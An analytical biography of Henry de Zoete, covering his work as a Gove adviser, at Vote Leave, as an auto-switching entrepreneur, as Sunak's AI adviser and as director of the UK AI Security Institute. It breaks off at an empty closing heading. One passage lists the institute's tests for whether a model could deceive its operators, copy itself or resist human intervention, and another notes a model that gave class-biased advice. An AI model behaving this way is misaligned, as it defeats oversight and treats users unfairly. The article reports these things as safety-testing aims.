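# Henry de Zoete: From Education Adviser and Start-up Founder to Director of the UK AI Security Institute

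## Education adviser, referendum campaigner and start-up founder, 2010-2022

Henry de Zoete is the director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests and researches advanced AI, and formerly advised Rishi Sunak on AI at 10 Downing Street. He studied politics at Bristol University and came to AI through Westminster and business. When the government rehired him in March 2026, its spokesperson called him a "former successful tech entrepreneur" (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). His standing in AI policy therefore rests partly on his earlier career.

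He has held three kinds of government post, each with different powers. A special adviser, or "spad", is a temporary government employee who is chosen by a minister and may give party-political advice. Ministers rarely advertise these jobs, the prime minister approves each appointment, and the adviser loses the job when the minister does. According to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*, a spad may write speeches, brief journalists and help plan policy, but may not manage public money or exercise ministers' legal powers. A permanent civil servant must stay politically impartial and keeps the job when the government changes. A non-executive board member is an outsider who sits on the board of a department or public body to advise and scrutinise it, but does not run it.

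De Zoete was a special adviser from 2010 to 2013 and a non-executive board member at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, from 2020 to 2024. Trendall notes that his post under Sunak was a civil service position, although it sounds like a special adviser's.

### The Department for Education, 2010-13

Before entering government, de Zoete was a research officer and campaigns manager at Reform, a think tank. He then moved to Portland, a public relations firm, where he helped the actress Joanna Lumley campaign for Gurkha soldiers' right to live in Britain. Michael Gove, the education secretary in the coalition government of 2010, first put forward Dominic Cummings, a more experienced political operator, as his adviser. Andy Coulson, an adviser to the prime minister, David Cameron, vetoed Cummings, apparently for fear of leaks, and de Zoete got a fast-tracked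 appointment instead, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Cummings and goings of Michael Gove's special advisers* (2011). Cummings joined the department in February 2011, after Coulson had left Downing Street, and worked closely with de Zoete.

Press work probably took up most of de Zoete's time. Sam Freedman, a policy adviser to Gove from 2010 to 2013, shared an office with the special advisers. His *How to be a Government Adviser* (2024) distinguishes communications advisers, policy advisers and a rarer "chief of staff" type. Communications advisers, he writes, seek good coverage for the minister, try to shut down bad stories and take journalists' calls at any hour. De Zoete later said he had been "at the mercy of the media 24/7" in an interview for Clic's *How we pulled off the best Dragons' Den deal in history*. That description and his time at Portland suggest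 he was a communications adviser, though people in a small ministerial office seldom keep to one job.

The team pushed schools to become academies, which are state-funded but independent of local councils, and backed free schools, which are new schools that outside groups set up. It moved GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at sixteen, away from coursework and towards final papers. It also cancelled Building Schools for the Future, a scheme to replace the country's secondary school buildings. Wonkhe's *The education policy odyssey of Dominic Cummings* also reports several small interventions in the curriculum.

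Freedman still defends the GCSE change. Teachers had told him privately that they were under pressure to fiddle coursework marks, and the department's data suggested that final exams would not harm poorer pupils. He is much more critical of the team's other reforms, writing that it should have slowed and simplified the building scheme and that it let academy trusts grow too fast because ministers wanted big numbers. Tes' *Gove adviser admits schools policies were incoherent* reports his argument that the freedoms Gove promised to academies clashed with a prescriptive curriculum. Freedman also thinks the team could have met its aims without turning everything into "a shouty fight", and he found Cummings increasingly hard to work with.

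It is hard to establish how much of this was de Zoete's doing. Special advisers have no formal power to make decisions, and Gove had several of them, as well as a whole department, working on the reforms. De Zoete's role as an adviser is not enough reason to credit him with academies or blame him for the cancelled school buildings.

His name came up in two disputes over the advisers' conduct. In September 2011 the *Financial Times* reported leaked emails in which Cummings urged colleagues to use private Gmail accounts instead of official ones. Two months earlier, someone had asked the department for the subject lines of Gove's emails to several people, including de Zoete, and had then narrowed the request to emails Gove sent to Cummings in late December 2010. The department replied that it held nothing. The requester then produced an email Gove had sent on 29 December from a private account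 to two special advisers, a civil servant, a Conservative MP and Cummings.

The department argued that the email was a political discussion and so fell outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, disagreed. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2012), the deputy commissioner, Graham Smith, judged that most of the email was an action plan for January 2011, with ideas for publicising academies and a free schools conference, and that this was departmental business. He found that the department had breached the Act by failing to disclose the email's details, but made no finding against de Zoete.

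The other dispute was over @toryeducation, an anonymous Twitter account that insulted journalists and Gove's critics and had called the *Observer*'s political editor "a Labour stooge". In February 2013 the *Observer* alleged that Cummings and de Zoete had contributed to the account. According to HuffPost's *Michael Gove Advisers Accused Of Twitter Smears Via @toryeducation*, the paper also alleged that the Conservative Party's head of press had asked the two men in 2011 to tone it down. Both men denied contributing to the account. Labour's education spokesman, Stephen Twigg, demanded a formal investigation, The Independent reported. Under the advisers' code, they would have been dismissed automatically if found to have spread "inappropriate material".

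The department answered that nobody had given it evidence of a breach, according to Civil Service World's *Spads in Twitter smear charge* (2013). The government's *Special advisers in post at 25 October 2013* (2013) still listed both advisers. That December the commissioner accepted, in the ICO's *Department for Education* (2013), that the department held no information on its advisers' use of Twitter accounts while on duty. The decision did not settle who wrote the tweets, and the allegation against de Zoete remains unproven.

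### Vote Leave

De Zoete rejoined Cummings for the 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. Cummings directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, and de Zoete was its digital director. By then he had also been running an energy business for two years.

Vote Leave spent more than £2.7 million on targeted online advertising, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Vote Leaves Brexit ads and targeting methods revealed by Facebook*. Many of the ads were about immigration, and others were about the National Health Service or animal rights. The campaign also ran a contest offering £50 million to anyone who guessed the results of all 51 matches in that summer's European football championship, and shared the data from the contest.

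AggregateIQ, a small Canadian company, created the ads. Its chief operating officer, Jeff Silvester, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that a mutual contact, Mark Gettleson, introduced the company to the campaign on 31 March or 1 April 2016. When the committee's chair asked whether the introduction was to Cummings, Silvester said it was to de Zoete. The chair then cited a letter in which Facebook dated AggregateIQ's first ads on referendum pages to February, before the introduction Silvester had described. Silvester replied that he knew of no such ads before the official campaign began in April.

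De Zoete was thus the first point of contact for the campaign's main advertising contractor. His later role is less clear, and his job title may be misleading. Cummings wrote in a blog post, quoted by the technology news site DIGIT, that people who normally worked in fields such as quantum information partly controlled the digital spending. They drew on "political input from Paul Stephenson and Henry de Zoete" and on AggregateIQ's skills. By that account, de Zoete contributed judgement about voters and messages while others did the technical work.

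Mobile Marketing Magazine also reports that Vote Leave and another campaign, BeLeave, broke electoral law by working together and sharing data. This allegation against the two organisations does not establish what de Zoete knew or did.

### From The Big Deal to Look After My Bills

After leaving the education department, de Zoete briefly considered becoming a teacher and, on the advice of friends, arranged to sit in a school for five days. He recalled in *Jazz Shaper* (2021), a radio interview sponsored by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that by the third day he knew he did not want the job. Instead, he and Will Hodson, a friend from Bristol, founded a business, The Big Deal, in 2014.

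The company used collective bargaining to get cheaper gas and electricity. The founders signed up households in bulk, with help from newspapers and other groups, and then asked energy suppliers to quote a price for them all. Hodson puts the membership at almost a million. De Zoete told Clic that the company saved its customers £100 million, or £280 per household on average. These are the founders' own figures. The savings imply about 357,000 households, so more than a third of the members seem to have taken a deal. In the first years, the founders barely drew salaries and put their own money in. By 2016, revenue had passed £1 million and the company was making a profit.

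The Big Deal's weakness was that most members did nothing when it offered them another good tariff a year later. Their deals usually lasted twelve months, after which the supplier moved them to a more expensive tariff. Prices could jump by 40 or 50 per cent, Hodson said. This inaction was typical of Britain, where about 23 million of the 28 million households had not changed supplier in the previous year, according to figures that GoCo Group (2019), the company that later bought the business, gave to the London Stock Exchange.

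Customers began to ask why the company could not switch tariffs for them, and late in 2016 the founders decided to offer this service, known as auto-switching. A customer signs up once and authorises the service to move them to a cheaper tariff each time a deal ends. The founders built a trial version in 2017, persuaded their five existing investors to let them abandon a profitable business, and formally launched Look After My Bills in 2018.

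Look After My Bills succeeded mainly through selling and design. Its technology was fairly ordinary, and its founders did not invent auto-switching. Hodson said other people were already doing it, and de Zoete thought the two of them should have moved sooner. De Zoete also conceded that rivals probably had products that did more, and attributed their own success to a very simple product and relentless marketing. Both founders gave much of the credit for the product to a senior colleague they had hired, who visited potential users at home to learn what made them nervous about handing over control. Another company, Energylinx, carried out the actual switches.

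The service was free to customers, so the money had to come from suppliers. British energy comparison sites normally earn a commission from the supplier for each customer who switches, and Campbell, in *Jenny Campbell reflects on negotiating the best deal*, describes the company she invested in as "an evolution of the comparison website". An ordinary site has to win the customer back every year, usually by advertising, whereas an auto-switcher can earn from the same customer again without paying to find them. GoCo Group was referring to this when it spoke of "sustainable recurring revenue". The model only works when there is a cheaper tariff to switch to.

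Y Combinator, a Californian investor that funds batches of very young companies and trains their founders for three months, backed Look After My Bills, though some accounts name The Big Deal instead. Y Combinator's directory entry, *Look After My Bills*, lists the firm in the Winter 2018 batch, and Y Combinator (2018) used the same name in an announcement on 5 March that year. The confusion probably arose because the company kept the older brand in its legal name, which GoCo's notice gives as This Is The Big Deal Limited, "trading as Look After My Bills". De Zoete told Julius Baer, a private bank, that Y Combinator's investment gave The Big Deal's investors confidence in the change of plan.

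### What the Dragons' Den stake was worth

In August 2018 the BBC broadcast the founders' appearance on *Dragons' Den*, where entrepreneurs pitch to five wealthy investors. All five made offers. Campbell, one of the five, recalls that Tej Lalvani opened by offering all the money for 7 per cent of the company, and that Peter Jones wanted 10 per cent and Touker Suleyman 8. After about three hours the founders sold 3 per cent to Lalvani and Campbell for £120,000.

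At £120,000 for 3 per cent, the deal valued the whole company at £4 million, or £3.88 million before the new cash. At Jones's 10 per cent, the same money would have valued it at only £1.2 million. The previous best deal on the programme, according to Milton-Jefferies (2018), in *Bristol Uni duo land best ever Dragons' Den deal*, was £100,000 for 5 per cent of a publishing business, which valued that business at £2 million. "The best deal in the show's history", a phrase that appears in de Zoete's government biography, therefore means that the founders gave up very little of their company for the money. The exposure was arguably worth more than the cash. The company had about 15,000 users when they pitched, 80,000 by early December and more than 150,000 by the following July.

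GoCo Group, the owner of the comparison site GoCompare, bought the company on 25 July 2019. Press accounts usually give the price as £12.5 million, but that was the most GoCo could have to pay. It paid £6 million at once and owed another £2.5 million later. The remaining £4 million was an "earn-out", which the sellers would receive only if the business performed well enough after the sale. The value of the 3 per cent stake depends on how much of this one counts:

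| Payments counted | Total price | Value of 3% | Multiple of £120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront payment only | £6.0m | £180,000 | 1.5 |
| Upfront and deferred payments | £8.5m | £255,000 | 2.1 |
| All payments, with the full earn-out | £12.5m | £375,000 | 3.1 |

These calculations assume the investors still held a full 3 per cent at the sale and shared equally in every payment. Clic's remark that the sale at least doubled the Dragons' money matches the middle row. Even the lowest figure is a good return for about a year.

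The sale was a clear success by British standards and a modest one by Silicon Valley's. De Zoete said that most American venture capitalists would have told the founders to raise more money and hold out for ten times the price. Hodson said they sold because five years in the energy market had taught them how volatile it was, and because GoCo could expand the service faster than they could. GoCo did expand it for a while. It had 300,000 live customers across Look After My Bills and weflip, its own auto-switching brand, at the end of 2019, according to GoCo Group's annual report for that year, and 483,000 by June 2020, according to its *2020 interim results* (2020). The publisher Future completed its purchase of the whole of GoCo in February 2021 (Future, 2021).

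A few months later, in the second half of 2021, wholesale gas prices soared and many small suppliers collapsed. The regulator's cap held down the price of default tariffs, so new fixed deals soon cost more than the tariffs that auto-switching was meant to help people escape. Auto-switching services then had no cheaper deals to offer customers, and so no switches to earn money from. Mishcon de Reya still introduced Look After My Bills that October as the country's largest free auto-switching service, but there is little public evidence of how it fared afterwards. De Zoete, who had sold the company two years earlier, told the same programme that he found the state of the market "slightly depressing". He rejected the idea that the small suppliers had deserved to fail, and expected the return of the large ones to be bad for consumers.

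### Board seats and start-up investments

By then de Zoete was back in government part-time. He joined the board of the Cabinet Office as a non-executive in 2020, when Gove was the minister in charge of the department and Cummings was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. He stayed until 2024, long after both had left those posts, and was also Sunak's AI adviser for the last part of his term. A non-executive has no authority over a department's staff or budget, so the seat is better evidence that ministers trusted him than that he shaped the Cabinet Office's work. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also lists seats on the boards of 38 Degrees, a grassroots campaigning organisation, from 2015 to 2018, and of Hornby, the model train maker, in 2022 and 2023.

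He had meanwhile become an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. According to the biography, he has made more than a hundred investments, though that number doesn't show how much he invested or how the companies turned out. He told Mishcon de Reya that he tried to be the kind of investor he would have wanted, since he and Hodson had had "some brilliant investors and some not so good ones".

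## AI adviser at No 10: the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute, 2023-24

In 2023, while still on the Cabinet Office's board, de Zoete became Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as adviser to the prime minister and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden. It gives no account of how Sunak came to choose him and no month for the appointment, so it is unclear whether he was in the role when the government made some of its main decisions on AI in spring 2023. He stayed until July 2024, the month Sunak lost the general election, according to a profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also titled *Henry de Zoete*.

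Although de Zoete had made his name as a Conservative adviser, this was a civil service post, which ruled out party work. The restriction probably mattered less in practice than on paper, since he was advising a prime minister who took a close personal interest in AI. According to his government biography, he worked on the UK's AI strategy, including the founding of AISI and the Bletchley Park summit, and later on the negotiations for a second summit in Seoul.

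### Sunak turns to frontier AI

The government had only recently adopted a light-touch, "pro-innovation" strategy, under which existing regulators would supervise how people used AI and nobody would regulate the underlying technology directly. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised doubts about whether this was enough, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

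On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the voluntary safety measures the companies were considering. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had not previously acknowledged an existential threat from AI in public. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star in Malaysia, he recalled that the pace of development had been "surprising even to them".

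Sunak and his technology secretary had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, the body that became AISI, in April. It already had £100 million of start-up funding when the three companies agreed to work with it at the May meeting. The New York Times slightly oversimplifies this history by tracing AISI to that meeting.

### From taskforce to institute

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. The Taskforce's first purpose was to help the UK adopt such models safely, partly to support economic growth and improve public services. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the Taskforce. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

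Ministers wanted the Taskforce to copy the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised the chair "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. But the Taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose top official answered for its spending, and it followed the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department.

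Hiring was the first problem. In the first progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. The figure reached 150 by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023), and 168 by January. Combined experience is an odd measure of a research body because it leaves out what the staff have found, but it does show that people were willing to leave AI companies and universities for the civil service, which officials had doubted. The Taskforce also recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

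On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks "at the frontier of AI". On 26 October Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, informed the House of Lords of this in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The change took effect on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The body's brief, which about seven months earlier had covered both promoting and examining AI, narrowed to safety research. DSIT's policy teams took over the search for public-sector uses of AI and the work of building up British AI capabilities.

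The founding policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or misuse biology and chemistry.
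- **Societal impacts:** bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily a determined attacker could break a model's safeguards or exploit weak security around it.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene. The institute might also track whether AI could help build more powerful AI.

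The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024-25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This annual amount was only part of the original £100 million, which covered two financial years.

### Testing by consent

The institute had no power over the companies it was to examine. DSIT wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not decide government regulation and would not be responsible for decisions to release models. It also would not certify models as safe, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

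Sunak defended this arrangement in October, in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*. He generally preferred to avoid regulation that might stifle innovation, and he doubted that Parliament could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He therefore argued that the state should first learn to test the models. He also said that companies should not be left to assess their own models, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

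Matt Clifford, the investor who helped organise the summit for Sunak, made a more detailed case to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it. Clifford thought this responsible, but said OpenAI could wait because it had no serious competitor. By late 2023, he argued, a company would lose business for every month it spent testing. He added that companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for the worst misuse.

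These are good reasons for the government to do its own testing, but weaker reasons for making that testing voluntary. If competition tempts a company to cut short its own tests, it also tempts the company to cut short the government's. Sunak's answer was really about timing, since a law written in 2023 might have fixed the wrong tests in place while researchers were still working out what a good test was. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside Clifford, also stressed how much there was still to learn about evaluation.

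Because access depended on their consent, the companies could decide whether to hand over a model, how long before release to do so, and what to do if the institute found something alarming. The terms of access were also negotiable. Clifford said the institute would test a model in the form the public would get. If the public could use it only through a chatbot, the testers would use a chatbot too and would not see the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. If a company planned to publish the weights, the testers would need the full model. The government had secured "logging-free access", which meant the companies would not use the testers' questions in future versions. Clifford called the access agreements "hugely complex", and in November 2023 officials were still negotiating them with the three leading companies.

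### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries took part, including the US and China. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, attended along with technology executives, according to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*.

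All 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls it a "landmark agreement" on the opportunities and risks of AI and the need for countries to act together. Before the summit, Sunak had pressed governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). Clifford said the declaration covered catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon, as well as harms to society. He told MPs that it was the first shared statement of what frontier AI was and the dangers it posed. He conceded that the negotiators had kept it fairly general and that it created no formal obligations.

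The second day had two parallel meetings. In one, ministers from all the countries, including China, agreed to produce a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. In the other, Sunak brought together the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and nine AI companies. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the British had added the French company Mistral and one of Elon Musk's companies. All nine agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before deploying them.

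China was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford said the British had never meant it to be, because Chinese and western AI companies served separate markets and the tests relied on security cooperation between allies. Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). That was a lot to claim for a testing agreement that the companies could in theory "walk away from" the next day, as Clifford told MPs. They did not do so immediately, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, though he did not say which models it had tested.

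De Zoete was the UK's co-lead negotiator, or "sherpa", for the Seoul summit that followed in May 2024. Sherpas do most of the negotiating before a summit begins, so there should be little left to settle when the leaders meet. They find out from one another what each leader could sign, go through drafts line by line and take the hardest points back to their own leaders. The role requires the leader's trust, because a sherpa who misjudges what the leader will accept is of no use to the other governments.

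Clifford and Jonathan Black had been the two sherpas at Bletchley. Clifford left government that same month, and Mian told MPs that DSIT had not decided who would lead on later summits. De Zoete helped to fill that gap. The main result in Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. Governments also agreed to build a network of national institutes like the British one. Neither of de Zoete's biographies names the other lead negotiator or describes which parts of the agreements he worked on.

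### Did de Zoete lead the work?

Both biographies go further than this. In the government's version he "led the UK's AI strategy", including the founding of the institute and the Bletchley summit, and the Oxford version is almost the same. People commonly supply their own profiles to organisations, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

Several other people have strong claims to credit for parts of the work. Sunak provided the political will. In *Business appointment application* (2025), ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the summit. Clifford helped design the Taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME, and used his contacts to link the government with the AI companies. He was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Civil servants under Sam Cannicott, head of the government's Office for AI, were also working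 on setting up the Taskforce, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*.

Hogarth then built the organisation, reporting to Sunak and the technology secretary. He credited Rajkumar with influencing many of the government's early efforts on AI safety. Oliver Ilott, who had run the domestic side of Sunak's private office, became the Taskforce's director and managed its civil servants. DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* now describes him as "a founding Director" of AISI. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, and Hogarth wrote four months later that recruits like her had "already created enormous value". Black brought diplomatic experience to the summit, having been a deputy national security adviser and the UK's sherpa at the G7 and G20, according to DIGIT.

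Accounts from the time rarely mention de Zoete. Hogarth thanked or praised many colleagues by name in his progress reports of September 2023 and February 2024, but not de Zoete. This proves fairly little, because Hogarth was writing about his own team and advisers in Downing Street usually work out of public view. Hogarth also reported to the prime minister, and de Zoete, as the prime minister's AI adviser, may well have handled much of that relationship, though this is a guess. The statements that he was central come from later. For example, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), which reports his appointment as the institute's director, credits him with "a key role" in its establishment.

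"Led" is therefore fair if it means that de Zoete was Sunak's main AI adviser inside No 10 at the time. Trendall calls him Sunak's "top AI adviser". The word is too strong if it suggests that he designed the Taskforce, ran the institute or negotiated the Bletchley Declaration, since the evidence for each points mainly to other people. His best-supported individual contribution is Seoul, although he shared that job.

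### Extreme risks and the companies' influence

The summit also drew considerable criticism. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, Amnesty International and Mozilla, called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) described their objections in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. They thought the summit focused on remote "existential risks" while people were already losing jobs or being refused loans because of algorithms. They also objected that the companies building frontier AI were helping to write the rules for it, while the workers and communities most affected had little say.

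Peta Masters, a computer scientist, suspected a commercial motive and worried that developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists, according to King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it. The Citizens, a campaign group, looked for conflicts of interest among Sunak's AI advisers in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023). It noted that Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and that Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI. It also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. The group did not name de Zoete.

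These connections do not show that anyone changed policy to please a company. Few people in 2023 both understood frontier models and had never worked for, invested in or taken money from the organisations building them. The policy itself is stronger evidence of company influence, because the government asked the companies to cooperate and put no legal duty on them.

Clifford and Mian rejected the choice between present and future risks. Clifford said that much more powerful models might be only a year away, and that the summit had covered bias as well. In one demonstration, the institute's researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian said that civil society groups had attended and that press reports had exaggerated the split between them and the technical experts. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National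 Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "for all the carping" the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety.

The critics were right about the emphasis, however. Clifford himself said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and the companies' testing agreement covered only the most extreme dangers. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute raised a question that the government found harder to answer: why were ministers so reluctant to regulate harms that researchers already understood? Sunak's argument that it was too early to write laws applies much better to dangers nobody has yet measured than to an algorithm that unfairly turns down loan applicants. The government could reply that existing regulators already dealt with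 such cases, but a summit on frontier AI could not settle whether those regulators were doing enough.

### After the 2024 election

De Zoete left Downing Street when Sunak did, but Labour kept the institute and several of the people who had built it. It renamed the institute in February 2025. According to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*, Clifford wrote the new government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and became AI Opportunities Adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, who accepted all 50 of the plan's recommendations. In August 2025 Leung became Starmer's AI adviser, and Ilott took charge of AI policy at DSIT.

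This continuity is good evidence that the institute was not just one prime minister's project. Other governments copied it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries and credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing.

Labour had promised to fill the gap in the regulation of frontier AI development, but had not done so by the time *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared. In November 2026, three years after Bletchley, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still could not compel a company to share a model and relied on companies' goodwill.

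## Return to government and the directorship of the AI Security Institute, 2024-26

After leaving Downing Street in July 2024, de Zoete became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. His profile there, *Henry De Zoete*, covers his earlier career but not his work at Oxford, so it is hard to say what he contributed to the study of AI institutions or summits. He was also a non-executive director of Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials to schools. Before the new Labour government gave him a job, he sat on the data and technology working group for its 10 Year Health Plan, a programme for reforming the NHS.

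### A part-time post under Labour

In March 2026 DSIT appointed him its AI and investment adviser, a part-time civil service post. Trendall describes the job as mainly attracting foreign investment and helping British technology companies grow, which meant dealing with investors and business leaders. He was also to represent the UK at international meetings and help with AI policy. He planned to keep his Oxford fellowship and his seat on Oak's board, but it is unclear whether he still held either after he became AISI's director.

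Trendall asked the department how many hours de Zoete would work, what his salary and grade were, whether it had advertised the post and whether it had considered anyone else. The department did not provide this information but said the appointment had complied with the recruitment rules. Civil service law normally requires a fair and open competition but allows exceptions, including for some short-term posts, so the department's statement does not establish whether there was a competition for the job.

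Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been the minister for digital identity, wrote on X that de Zoete was "exactly what we need more of". The choice of a former Gove adviser and Vote Leave campaigner is less surprising because Labour had already kept many of Sunak's AI officials.

There does not appear to be a public list of the start-ups de Zoete had invested in, or a published account of how DSIT or AISI handled his holdings. This is not evidence of a conflict of interest, because civil servants can declare their interests to their department privately, and many of the companies may have nothing to do with frontier AI.

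MPs were alert to such questions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September about Matt Clifford's plan to take a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" but did not mention de Zoete.

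### The institute he took over

De Zoete became director of AISI in August 2026. He replaced Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, who had been interim director since autumn 2025 and was returning to the agency. Beaumont's appointment had appeared to "cement AISI's focus on national security", according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. De Zoete's experience was in politics, business and negotiation rather than intelligence or technical research. This arguably suited an institute that could do little testing without the cooperation of companies and foreign governments.

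The institute had begun to turn towards security in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although bias had been part of its founding brief. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

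The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the move in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. Kyle described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess what models could do in dual-use science. He also kept loss of control among the institute's concerns, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The renamed institute therefore dropped one part of its work and gave more weight to others.

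AISI credited Beaumont with guiding it "through rapid growth", UKTN reported. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", but gave no budget or headcount to support the claim.

By the autumn, the Cabinet Office was probably the department in charge of the AI Security Institute (AISI), since it answered press questions about AISI and announced changes to its leadership. UKTN had reported in August that the government had scrapped DSIT, AISI's original department. AISI's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT in the autumn, but the site was probably out of date. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attended Cabinet.

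### De Zoete, Burnikell and Leung

When AISI announced de Zoete's appointment, it also named Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. Burnikell had been at the organisation from the start, although UKTN presented both men as joining it. According to his official biography, he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce and later deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams.

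The biography gives his title as chief strategy officer, but AISI's website attributes the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), to "AISI's Directors". The most likely explanation is that "director" is a civil service grade as well as a job title, so two people can hold the grade while only one runs the organisation. MPs and journalists treated de Zoete as the head of AISI, and UKTN named him alone as "the director". There is no published division of duties, but Burnikell's experience suggests that he supplied much of the scientific and institutional knowledge that de Zoete lacked.

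That knowledge soon mattered more, because on 23 September the government announced that Jade Leung would step back from her full-time roles as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of the month, citing personal circumstances. The government appointed her vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. AISI kept her advice, but within two months of his appointment de Zoete had lost the executive who had helped build its technical research.

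### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

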